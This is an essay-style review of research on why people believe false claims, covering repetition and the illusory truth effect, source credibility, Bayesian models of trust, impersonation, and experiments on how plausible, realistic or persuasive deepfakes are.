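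Claims that are easy to process don't always seem truer. Unkelbach showed in 2007 that the effect reverses when people have learned, without necessarily noticing, to associate ease with falsehood. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that repetition also made people more likely to think a statement had circulated as fake news on social media. People seem to treat familiarity as support for whatever the experimenter asks about. Someone who expects a feed full of lies might therefore take familiarity as a sign that a claim is false.

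Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, from 2017, attributes the ease of processing repeated statements to links between ideas in memory. A statement refers to things a person already knows something about, whether or not the person links them. Most people already link students with teachers, for example, but few link sailors with secretaries. Reading that the capybara is a marsupial creates or strengthens a link between the two ideas, so the statement fits together better at the next reading. The theory is compatible with the fluency account, since well-linked ideas are easier to process, but it implies that repeating a statement's meaning matters more than repeating its words.

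Some evidence suggests that familiar wording alone isn't enough to make a claim feel true. In the experiments in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people who had read a similarly worded statement with a conflicting meaning rated the later statement as less true. Familiar wording alone should have raised their ratings. Ye and colleagues found that paraphrases raised truth ratings no less than exact repeats did, although they had only 16 results for paraphrases.

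Referential theory also helps to explain why distraction can weaken the effect of repetition. In Gilbert's Hopi experiment, people who were interrupted while reading mistook more false statements for true ones. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, expected distraction to strengthen the effect of repetition too, by taking people's minds off the question of truth. They had people count the vowels in one word of each statement, or decide whether the thing it named was bigger than a shoebox. The extra task made no difference in their first experiment, with 132 people, but across all three experiments repetition had a larger effect on people without the extra task. Someone busy counting vowels may think too little about the meaning to form a link.

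But the referential account does not obviously explain why people are more likely to believe a claim when the print is easy to read, because legible print adds no links between ideas. Both kinds of ease probably contribute.

### Photographs that prove nothing

Newman and others reported in 2012 that people were more inclined to believe a claim when a related photograph appeared beside it, even though the photograph was no evidence for the claim. A picture of a giraffe, for example, doesn't help anyone decide whether giraffe pregnancies last 425 days. One possible explanation is fluency, since a photograph makes the subject easier to picture. If so, an image could make a caption more believable without looking like proof of it.

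Pictures make claims feel true less dependably than repetition does. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* also tested statements with and without pictures, and found that the pictures made no difference, although repetition did. One failure to find the effect doesn't refute it, but suggests that adding a stock photograph to a false claim will not reliably make people believe it.

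### Why knowledge does not fully protect people

Researchers long assumed that repetition could influence only people who didn't know the answer. A person who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean should reject a statement that the Atlantic is, however familiar it sounds. In 2015 Fazio and others tested this assumption against the opposite one, that people use their knowledge only when ease has not already settled the matter. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) describe the two models in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*

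A simplified version shows how the models differ. Take a false statement. Let k be the probability that a person knows it is false, and f the probability that ease leads them to answer "true". Suppose they guess, with even odds, when neither decides the answer. If knowledge comes first, the probability that they answer "true" is:

(1 − k) × (f + (1 − f)/2)

If ease comes first, it is:

f + (1 − f) × (1 − k)/2

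Suppose that 80% of people know the statement is false, and that repetition raises f from 0.1 to 0.2. If knowledge comes first, the share of people who answer "true" rises from 11% to 12%. If ease comes first, it rises from 19% to 28%. If everyone knows the answer (k = 1), repetition has no effect in the knowledge-first model, but in the ease-first model it still raises the share who answer "true" by 10 percentage points.

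Lacassagne and colleagues report that the ease-first model fitted the data from two experiments and the knowledge-first model did not. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) reports that in that research, even people who later recognised the falsehoods had judged about 40% of them true.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Richter and colleagues, in which firm beliefs largely protected people from false statements. But Richter's team used falsehoods that people reject at once, such as "Soft soap is edible", whereas the false claim about the Atlantic is more plausible because the Atlantic really is an enormous ocean. People may know the right answer and still not retrieve it when a wrong one sounds close enough. Fazio's team expected people to use their knowledge if an error was glaring.

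### Does repetition work on implausible claims?

If repetition helped only claims that were already plausible, plausibility would have an even greater advantage over realism. If it worked on any claim, a propagandist could make even an absurd claim plausible over time by repeating it.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on 409 people. The statements were obscure trivia and claims that almost nobody could believe, such as "The earth is a perfect square". People rated how interesting half of the statements were, answered unrelated questions for about two minutes, and then rated the truth of all the statements from 1 to 6. Repetition raised the average truth rating for false trivia from 3.39 to 3.77. The average for the absurd statements went from 1.11 to 1.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

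Fake news usually falls between these extremes. In a second experiment, 949 people saw real and fake headlines from around the 2016 US election, laid out as Facebook posts, and said whether they would share them. They then rated the accuracy of these and other headlines from 1 to 4. One earlier viewing raised the average rating for fake headlines from 1.65 to 1.77. Ratings rose for headlines that went against a person's politics as well as for those that fit them. The increase was about the same when the fake headlines had first appeared with a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. In a third experiment, the effect lasted a week.

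Other differences in the same experiment were larger than the 0.12-point effect of repetition. Fake headlines that suited a person's politics scored 0.19 points higher than those that didn't. Real headlines scored 0.96 points higher than fake ones, eight times the effect of repetition. So people relied mainly on the content, and a single repetition raised scores only a little.

A small average change can still matter for people who are close to believing a false claim. Pennycook and colleagues counted the participants whose average rating for fake headlines was on the "accurate" side of the scale. The count nearly doubled, from 38 for new headlines to 73 for repeated ones, but remained below 8% of participants.

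### The trouble with the ends of a scale

Nearly everyone gave the claim that the earth is square the lowest possible rating, a 1. If repetition had made it seem slightly less ridiculous, most people would still have chosen 1, and the experiment would not have detected the change.

Repetition can raise people's private sense of how true a statement is by the same amount for every statement, yet produce a smaller visible gain for those that almost nobody or almost everybody believes. Suppose that this sense follows a bell curve, that people answer "true" when it passes a certain threshold, and that repetition raises it by a fifth of a standard deviation. If 50% of people call a statement true when it is new, 58% will call it true when it is repeated, a gain of eight percentage points. A statement that starts at 10% will rise to 14%, and one that starts at 1% will rise to 1.7%, a gain of less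 than one point. The gain also shrinks close to 100%.

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook proposed this account in 2019. In their experiment, as Lacassagne and colleagues describe it, people answered "true" or "not true" to statements from every level of plausibility. Repetition clearly made people more likely to answer "true" to moderately plausible statements, but had no detectable effect on the most and least plausible ones. This fits the account, but it can't confirm the most surprising part, that repetition makes even absurd claims seem truer. The results for absurd claims would look the same if repetition had no effect on them.

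Lacassagne and colleagues therefore tried to reveal a hidden effect. They took the 16 least plausible statements from that experiment, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". Each of 232 people saw half of them five times, then rated all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. The experiment can't show whether the extra repetitions or the finer scale revealed the effect, because both changed at once.

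The result supports the idea that repetition can make even absurd claims seem truer, but people still thought the statements were plainly false. About 53% of people rated the repeated statements as truer, 19% showed no difference, and 28% rated them as less true. Some of this variation is surely noise, but some people may have learned during the experiment that repeated statements were nonsense.

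### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a more realistic test, because many people find them implausible but some believe them. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) followed up an experiment by Béna and others in which repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy statements. The conspiracy statements were also less plausible, so the difference might have arisen because their ratings were near the bottom of the scale, where an effect is harder to detect.

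To remove this problem, Bowes and Fazio matched the two kinds of statement. They asked 96 people to rate conspiracy statements for accuracy, and paired each one they kept with a false trivia statement that had almost the same average rating. For example, they paired a claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices (1.62 out of 6) with a claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land (1.65). They gave the resulting 36 pairs to 296 American adults, following a preregistered plan.

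Repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy statements from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95, standardised effects of 0.18 and 0.26. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition works similarly on both kinds of statement when they are equally plausible.

The evidence that repetition affects trivia and conspiracy theories equally is thin. By the paper's own calculation, the experiment had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. An analysis that allowed for differences between individual statements found a slightly larger effect for trivia. In another analysis, the data were 1.72 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which barely favours equality. The experiment does show that repetition can make conspiracy theories more believable,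 and that most of the fourfold gap in the earlier work probably came from plausibility.

### How far repetition can go

Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, but later repetitions add less than early ones. Hassan and Barber showed people true but obscure facts up to 27 times in a session of about an hour, and asked them a week later how true the facts were, on a scale from 1 to 6. New facts averaged 3.64, facts seen once 4.26, facts seen nine times 4.78 and facts seen 27 times 4.87. The first exposure accounted for about half of the total gain, and the last 18 for less than a tenth. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the final sample had only 57 people, but a smaller experiment with up to nine exposures showed a similar pattern.

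The effect of repetition also weakens with time. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had people in the UK sort 64 trivia statements by topic, then rate the truth of a different portion of them, along with new statements, in each of four sessions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the advantage of repeated statements fell from 0.68 points immediately to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. This is stronger evidence than an earlier meta-analysis that found no link between delay and the size of the effect, because the meta-analysis mostly compared different studies, while Henderson and colleagues followed the same people, 507 of whom completed every session.

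We can express these effects in terms of Bayes' rule by treating the bottom of each rating scale as a probability of 0% and the top as 100%. An average rating then becomes an average probability, and the change in odds shows how strong evidence would have to be to have the same effect as repetition. Ratings aren't really probabilities, so the figures below are approximate.

| Experiment | New | Repeated | Odds multiplied by |
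|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, trivia, immediately | 52% | 63% | 1.6 |
| Henderson and colleagues, trivia, after a month | 52% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, fake headlines | 22% | 26% | 1.2 |
| Bowes and Fazio, conspiracy statements | 37% | 38% | 1.1 |
| Lacassagne and colleagues, absurd statements, five exposures | 6% | 9% | 1.4 |

Even the largest of these multipliers is smaller than the 2 assigned to a crude fake in the earlier example. It would raise a claim with a prior of 1/3 to 44%, but one with a prior of 0.001 to only 0.0016. Raising the second claim to 1/3 would require multiplying its odds by about 500, which repetition alone is very unlikely to do because its returns diminish. Repetition won't make most people believe that the earth is square, but it can tip people who are undecided and prepare an audience for a fake that appears soon afterwards.

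Reminders spread over weeks may strengthen belief more than a single burst, because each can renew a fading effect. Hasher and colleagues spaced their sessions two weeks apart, and belief in the repeated statements kept rising. But they ran only three sessions, all with plausible statements. These experiments don't reproduce hearing a claim hundreds of times over several years, often from friends and politicians who appear to believe it. Hearing it from many people may also give a listener some reason to think it is true, so fluency alone would not explain any growth in belief.

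Obvious repetition can also make a claim less believable. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview where the founder of a microcredit scheme said up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. The repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also led readers to suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief.

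People who find a claim more believable may not act on it. In an experiment from *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them about a third of a standard deviation more accurate than people who saw them once did, but the two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated.

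## How much does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Repetition makes a claim more familiar whoever makes it, but people also believe some speakers more readily than others. In a classic experiment, described in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles that took a position on an issue and varied the source named for each one. At first, readers discounted articles from sources they did not trust, but their doubts faded as they stopped connecting what they had read with where it came from. According to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary, after four weeks articles by less credible authors were just as likely as those by experts to have changed people's minds. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the sleeper effect.

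People can forget a source in much less than four weeks. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes a 1998 experiment in which Law showed people short marketing claims, such as that British Airways had flown the most transcontinental passengers. Some claims supposedly came from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, and others from an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, people rated how true the same claims were, without seeing the sources, along with some new claims. They gave higher ratings to claims from trustworthy sources only if they remembered the source. If they had forgotten it, they rated even claims from untrustworthy sources as truer than new claims, because they were familiar.

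A source's credibility has a moderate effect while people still have the source in mind. The same article cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and others, in which credible sources changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than less credible ones right after the message. This difference is close to the average effect of repetition on truth ratings, although attitudes and truth ratings are different measures.

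### Judging the speaker by the claim

People's trust in a speaker affects how far they believe a claim, but the claim is also evidence about how far to trust the speaker. Someone who hears a stranger insist that the earth is flat learns almost nothing about the earth's shape, but has good reason to trust the stranger less.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann set out a simple model of this in 2003. A reliable speaker always reports the truth, while an unreliable one in effect flips a coin to decide whether to assert a claim or deny it. Let h be the listener's prior probability that the claim is true, and r the prior probability that the speaker is reliable. If the claim is true, the speaker asserts it with probability r + (1 − r)/2, or (1 + r)/2. If it is false, only an unreliable speaker asserts it, with probability (1 − r)/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

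L = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

Bayes' rule also gives the probability that the speaker is reliable, now that the listener has heard the claim:

rh / (rh + (1 − r)/2)

The table compares a trusted speaker (r = 0.8, so L = 9) with a doubtful one (r = 0.2, so L = 1.5).

| Belief in the claim beforehand | Belief after the trusted speaker asserts it | Trust in that speaker afterwards | Belief after the doubtful speaker asserts it |
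|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

When the trusted speaker makes a claim that the listener considered 10% likely, the listener raises it to even odds but loses nearly half of their trust in the speaker. If the listener considered the claim only 0.1% likely, they reject it and stop trusting the speaker.

The claim ends up more likely true than false only if h is greater than (1 − r)/2, the chance that this speaker would assert the claim if it were false. So a source can make an implausible claim believable as long as the claim was already more likely than an error or lie from that source. h must exceed 10% for the trusted speaker and 1% for a speaker with r = 0.98.

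The coin flip is a crude assumption. A newspaper that prints a winning lottery number reports a claim whose prior is one in millions, yet it loses no credibility, because an unreliable newspaper would have been just as unlikely to print that number. In general, if an unreliable speaker would make the claim with probability a, trust in the speaker rises when h is greater than a and falls when h is smaller. Liars tend to choose claims their audience will accept, so a is high for those claims, and hearing one should raise trust less than the table suggests.

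Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people use the source to judge the message and the message to judge the source. They also considered a rival model by Olsson and Angere, in which a speaker can be less accurate than a coin flip. For example, a listener who hears a used-car dealer praise one car over another may take that as evidence for the other car.

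In the first pair of experiments by Collins and colleagues, people read short scenarios. In one, Michael, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either plenty of fluids (the expected remedy) or Valium (the unexpected one) for a severe cough. In the first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing each claim was before and after learning who had made it. In the second, another 131 rated how reliable each source was before and after reading the claim. The researchers then repeated both experiments with 79 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The table shows the average changes in ratings on scales from 0 to 10.

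| Rating | First experiments | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after a reliable source made it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after an unreliable source made it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Source, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Only the last figure in the second column could easily be due to chance. The unexpected claims may have been less surprising to the Mechanical Turk participants, who initially rated them 4.31 on average, compared with 2.96 in the first experiment. In the coin-flip model, a claim near the midpoint barely affects trust.

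The falls in the second row support Olsson and Angere, because a coin-flipping source should leave belief unchanged. However, people were asked how "convincing" the claim was, and they may have been rating how persuasive Michael was without concluding that the opposite was true.

In a third experiment, with 416 people, Collins and colleagues did not mention reliability. People read an expected or an unexpected claim, followed by a neutral one from the same speaker, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem prevents heart attacks and strokes. Participants found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Most of the gap came from the unexpected claims, which seem to lower trust in a speaker more than expected claims raise it. People who first read an expected claim rated the neutral one only 0.09 points higher than people who read the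 neutral claim alone, a difference that may be noise.

### When a publisher's name adds something

Social media companies have tried to help users judge news by making its publisher easier to see. Dias, Pennycook and Rand tested this approach in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (2020). They showed 562 Americans 24 published headlines, half true and half false, laid out as Facebook posts. Some people saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey print, and some also saw a large banner with its logo. Showing the publisher made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the headlines were, or to whether they would share them. In a second experiment with 1,845 people, the banner again had no effect.

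To find out why, Dias and colleagues asked other people how much they trusted the publishers, and compared the answers with how accurate each headline seemed to people who did not know its source. The correlation was 0.73 for the 24 headlines. For 600 popular headlines from 60 mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake-news sites, it was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. Sites that people distrust tend to publish headlines that people already find hard to believe, so the logo adds little information.

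In a final experiment, with 2,007 people, the publisher's name mattered only when it clashed with the headline. A trusted name made implausible headlines seem more accurate, and a distrusted name made plausible ones seem less accurate. The two-way model predicts the first effect, although trusted publishers had few implausible headlines for it to apply to. The second effect can mislead people. Dias and colleagues checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood. They could not determine whether the other 21 were true. Readers who relied on the publisher's name would have doubted more true headlines than false ones.

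The effect of source cues is clearer when researchers assign them at random, so that the content gives no clue to the source. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* did this with statements that Norwegian students rated for truth from 1 to 6. Ratings averaged 4.36 for statements attributed to an expert institution, 4.06 for those with no source, and 3.73 for those attributed to a layperson with an unrelated job. In a later experiment, German participants rated headlines that had scored near the middle of the scale in a pilot study. Ratings averaged 3.90 with the name and logo of a real news outlet, 3.49 with no source, and 3.43 with an invented outlet. Participants said they distrusted the invented outlets, but believed their headlines about as much as anonymous ones. In this experiment, a forger would have gained about 0.4 points over an anonymous headline by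 using a real outlet's name and logo, and nothing by inventing an outlet.

The same experiments compared source cues with repetition. In two of them, the source had the larger effect. In the last, repetition raised ratings by 0.54 points, while a real outlet raised them by only 0.28 over an invented one, and people believed repeated headlines from invented outlets more than new headlines from trusted ones. The two effects added up, roughly as Bayes' rule predicts for claims of middling plausibility, because multiplying the odds by a modest factor near 50% shifts the probability by about the same number of points each time.

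Repeating a false detail may mislead people more than having extra speakers mention it. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...* (O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 535 people in total. Participants watched part of a television drama about a bank robbery, then read or watched three witness interviews containing false details. They were more likely to misremember a detail if it came up three times, but it made no difference whether one witness or three had mentioned it, even when a different actress played each witness on video. People seem to have relied on familiarity instead of counting the sources, although three independent witnesses are better evidence than one who repeats the same thing.

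### Stealing a trusted name

In 2018 a video reporting the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp. It had the BBC's logo and graphics, and an actor playing a journalist in a copy of a BBC studio. A company had made it to see how its clients would react to a disaster and had labelled it as fiction on YouTube, but the copies on WhatsApp lacked the label. The BBC had to issue a clarification, and four years later the clip spread again. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) describes the case and tests what a stolen name adds to a false message.

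In one study, 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK saw a realistic mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and came either with a BBC News logo and link or with no source. Participants rated its accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

| Message | No source | BBC News |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| False | 1.65 | 1.89 |

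The BBC label raised the average rating by about 0.2 points. True messages scored 0.16 points higher than false ones, so a false message with the label was rated about as highly as a true one without it. The label also made people less likely to ask the sender for more information, which makes it less likely that anyone will challenge a false message. It had no clear effect on whether they would share the message.

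The BBC label raised belief in both true and false messages, though it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. It didn't clearly reduce people's ability to tell true from false. The gap between ratings of true and false messages was 0.13 points with the label and 0.19 without it. Vaccari and colleagues stress that the gap with the label was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two gaps was also well within chance.

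The true and false messages were also hard to tell apart by their content. The false climate message put the cooling from the Sun's natural cycle at 2°C this century, while the accurate one put it at 0.1 to 0.2°C. The experiment therefore shows how a trusted name affects a claim that most readers can't check, but not whether the BBC's name would make readers believe a claim they found absurd.

Impersonating a source is also useful only with people who trust that source. Vaccari and colleagues describe Tsang's Hong Kong experiment on WhatsApp messages about the police response to protests against an extradition bill. Across the whole sample, the source did not affect whether people thought the news was false, but it did among supporters of the bill when the source was a newspaper that sided with the opposition.

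### Borrowing a face or a voice

Impersonation manipulates the source cue, because a forger who clones someone's face or voice exploits the trust that person has earned. The clone's realism also becomes part of that cue, since the person's reputation is relevant only if the words really came from them.

The coin-flip model can include this. Let g be the probability the viewer gives to the recording being genuine, and suppose that a forger chooses words without regard to the truth. The speaker's reliability then falls from r to r × g. For a claim with a prior of 50%, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 raises belief from 70% to 86% if the viewer trusts the speaker (r = 0.8), but only from 55% to 59% if the viewer has little trust in the speaker (r = 0.2). More realism therefore helps a forger most when viewers already trust the person being imitated.

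People also have expectations about what a familiar speaker would say. A forger who wants people to believe the message itself, such as a deepfaked doctor's advice on a drug, needs a credible speaker. A forger who wants people to believe that a politician made a shocking remark needs the remark to sound in character, even if nobody trusts the politician. The safest impersonation for a forger is a trusted person saying something ordinary, such as a deepfaked chief executive asking for a routine payment.

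When a recording shows someone speaking out of character, viewers can doubt the recording or change their opinion of the person. A consistent reasoner would mostly revise whichever belief was weaker beforehand. Most viewers of the implausible Pelosi videos did not accept them as authentic, which limits how much such a fake can harm the person it depicts. Viewers would have fewer expectations of an obscure local politician to weigh against the recording.

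Listeners seem to form these expectations very quickly. The N400, a brain response recorded with electrodes on the scalp, peaks about 400 milliseconds after something unexpected. In the experiments in *Yes, You Can?* (2013), false statements about general knowledge produced an N400 whoever the speaker was, but false political statements produced a similar response only when the speaker was a high-profile politician, the minister of finance.

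Noticing that a speaker is out of character does not always destroy trust. In a 2026 experiment, Monahhova and others at HSE, a Russian university, played cloned voices to 61 people, half of them supporters of COVID-19 vaccination and half opponents, according to a press release from the university. One voice belonged to a doctor known for supporting vaccination, the other to an actress known for opposing it. At some point, each voice contradicted that person's real position. The doctor's contradiction produced an N400, a brain response to unexpected words, while the actress's produced a much weaker one or none. Yet listeners on both sides still found the doctor more persuasive and trustworthy than the actress.

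HSE presents this as evidence that authority can outweigh contradiction, but the two people it compares differ in much more than medical authority. A doctor could lose a lot of trust through a contradiction and still be trusted more than an actress. The Pelosi experiment is better evidence on this point because it compared the same speaker in and out of character. Far fewer viewers accepted the videos in which she was out of character.

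Researchers can vary an unknown speaker's credibility without contradicting what viewers already expect of that person. For *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made a deepfake in which a woman accuses a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In one of their experiments, with 1,250 people in the UK, a voiceover first introduced her to some viewers as a respected local doctor and to others as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Some also saw a warning that the video was probably a deepfake.

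Viewers who heard the flattering introduction thought the video's information more reliable and the politician more likely to be guilty. The introduction affected guilt ratings more than the warning did, but it had no detectable effect on whether viewers thought the video was a deepfake. The Pelosi viewers had complained about the picture when the words didn't fit the speaker. Here the script never changed and the witness had no known views for it to contradict, so viewers had no such reason to doubt the picture.

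The witness's honesty and her standing as a respected doctor should matter only if she really made the accusation. The warning did reduce guilt ratings more when she seemed credible, because there was more misplaced trust to remove. But even with both the warning and the damaging introduction, the video had about half the influence it had with the flattering introduction and no warning. The two introductions also gave the witness different names, one much longer and less familiar to British listeners, which may have contributed to the difference.

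In an earlier experiment with another 1,250 people, Spearing and colleagues tried to lower the witness's credibility by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one, since other research had found prejudice against foreign accents. Instead, British viewers found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, and gave higher guilt ratings after watching it. The researchers suggest that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. If so, the accent affected belief by making the voice seem more realistic, though the researchers meant it as a cue about the source.

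## In experiments, does a more plausible fake or a more realistic one change belief more?

Researchers have varied the words of a fake, its medium and its technical quality, mostly in separate experiments. Changing the words has usually made a large difference to belief, while changing the medium or the quality has had mixed effects. These results don't show that plausibility matters more in general, because researchers have tended to change the words more drastically than the quality. Researchers also often have trouble changing one feature of a video without changing how viewers see the others. For example, Spearing and colleagues gave a witness a different accent to make her less credible, but seem to have made her synthetic voice more convincing instead.

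### Changing the words

Hameleers and colleagues came closest to varying plausibility alone, because all of their Pelosi fakes used the same footage. In July 2022, they ran the experiment with 601 American adults, some of whom saw a genuine video of her instead of a fake. Asking whether the video was real might have made people suspicious, so they asked viewers only to write their thoughts about it. They sorted the answers into acceptance, doubt, rejection and comments that did not address authenticity, such as insults.

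Among viewers of the plausible fake, 11.1% doubted or rejected it (7.4% doubted that it was authentic and 3.7% were sure it was fake). Among viewers of the implausible fakes, 39.2% did (18.7% and 20.5%). The odds of doubting or rejecting the video were about five times as high when the words were implausible (odds ratio 5.13, 95% confidence interval 3.45 to 7.63). It made little difference whether Pelosi attacked her own party or praised the other one.

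The reasons viewers gave for distrusting the videos also depended on the words.

| Reason for distrust | Plausible fake | Implausible fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi seemed insincere | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| The video looked artificial or manipulated | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| The words did not match her known views | 5.8% | 47.1% |

Hameleers and colleagues do not make clear whether these are percentages of all viewers or only of those who expressed distrust, so the comparison between the columns is more informative than the figures themselves. The middle row is the most surprising, because the footage was the same for all the scripts. Viewers also gave the videos similar quality ratings whichever script was used. Perhaps people looked harder for flaws once the words had made them suspicious. They may also have mentioned flaws to justify a doubt that came from the words.

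The first row shows that viewers can accept a recording as real without believing the speaker. Many viewers of the plausible fake thought Pelosi had given the speech but had not meant it. Some said she seemed to be reading a script, and one said she looked as if someone had forced her to make the video at gunpoint.

Democrats and Republicans did not differ reliably in how they classified the videos. This suggests that viewers relied on what both parties know about Pelosi's views rather than on whether they liked her, although the estimate was imprecise.

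Hameleers and colleagues tested only one very well-known politician, with one plausible script, two extreme ones and nothing in between. Their conclusion that implausible content may arouse suspicion however good AI becomes may be true, but they could not test it because they did not vary realism.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) used a wider range of content. In the second of their two experiments, run in autumn 2020, 5,724 Americans looked through eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Washington University in St. Louis gives the results for individual clips in *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Only 21% of people correctly identified a short fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified a fake of Donald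 Trump announcing his resignation as president.

This gap is far larger than the one in the Pelosi experiment, but plausibility may not explain all of it. The clips also differed in style, setting, quality and the politician they showed. And viewers knew that Trump had not resigned, so they could reject that clip without judging whether it sounded likely.

The same people also saw genuine clips whose content could be unwelcome or surprising. One was leaked footage in which Barack Obama hinted at a deal with the Russian president after the coming election. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20% of Democrats did. Another, which 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought was authentic, showed Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19. A genuine recording may therefore fail to convince most of an audience. These figures don't separate what people expected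 from what they wanted to believe, since party affects both.

### Changing the medium

If people trust recordings because they resemble the world, a false story should deceive more people as a video than as text. In their first experiment, Barari and colleagues worked with a professional actor and industry partners to create a fake scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They placed it in a mock Facebook feed among real stories about the candidates. Some participants got the scandal as a deepfake video, and others got it as audio, text or a comedy sketch with an impersonator.

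The video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the audio and text did, but the difference was not significant. It also did not lower them significantly more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

These figures suggest that a recording added nothing to the bare story, though flaws in the video may have cancelled out any advantage it had as a recording. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) raise this possibility in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, saying that viewers may have noticed distortions, or hints of satire such as comic timing. In one of their experiments, people who were looking for fakes correctly classified deepfakes from Barari's research 83% of the time, so these fakes did have flaws. Someone scrolling through a feed would probably notice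 less.

Dan reached the opposite conclusion. Dan's fake scandal videos damaged reputations, while text did not. Both cheapfakes and deepfakes about sex, corruption or prejudice changed attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it.

The choice of politician may explain part of the conflict. Barari and colleagues used a famous candidate many Americans had firm opinions about. Dan's politician was fictitious, according to Weikmann and colleagues, so viewers had no earlier knowledge of the person to weigh against the recording. Under Bayes' rule, strong evidence moves unsure people most. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different scandals and different fakes. Differences in what the teams measured can't explain the whole conflict, since both measured attitudes to the politician.

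Other comparisons of deepfakes with text have also had mixed results. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2017 and April 2024. They found 22 relevant papers, but only six compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation. Two found that deepfakes created no more false memories than text did, and two found that people considered deepfakes no more credible than text. The remaining two found deepfakes more vivid and more credible than text or text with a photograph.

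Ching and colleagues conclude that deepfakes have no clear advantage over older kinds of misinformation, but six studies are too few to rule one out. None of the 22 papers measured effects after a delay, so they can't show whether people remember a video for longer than a headline. Few of the experiments checked how convincing the deepfake was before using it, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result came from the medium or from a bad fake.

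Groh and colleagues instead tested which medium makes a fake easier to detect. They showed 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half real and half fabricated, in seven formats to 501 people. They told participants that half of the speeches were fake and gave the right answer after each judgment.

| Format | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
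| Audio | 81% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

In a second run of the experiment, with 41,313 people who came across it online, accuracy rose from 43% for transcripts, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 83% for video with sound. In both runs, people made more mistakes with text than with video, though a simple reading of the realism heuristic would suggest the opposite. Pictures and sound gave them more chances to notice that something was wrong.

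Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. But people were close to guessing when they judged the transcripts, so the fabricated words must have sounded about as likely as the real ones, and people could do well only by attending to the delivery. Hameleers and colleagues instead kept the footage constant and gave Pelosi words that were wildly out of character. Neither experiment can show which kind of clue people generally rely on more, because in each experiment one of the two was of little use.

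### Changing the quality

A fairer test of realism compares better and worse versions of the same fake. In a later experiment with 302 people, Groh and colleagues improved the deepfakes with the best software of 2023 and voiced them with either an actor or a text-to-speech program trained on the presidents' voices. People correctly identified 83% of the deepfakes when an actor voiced them, but only 72% when the voice was synthetic.

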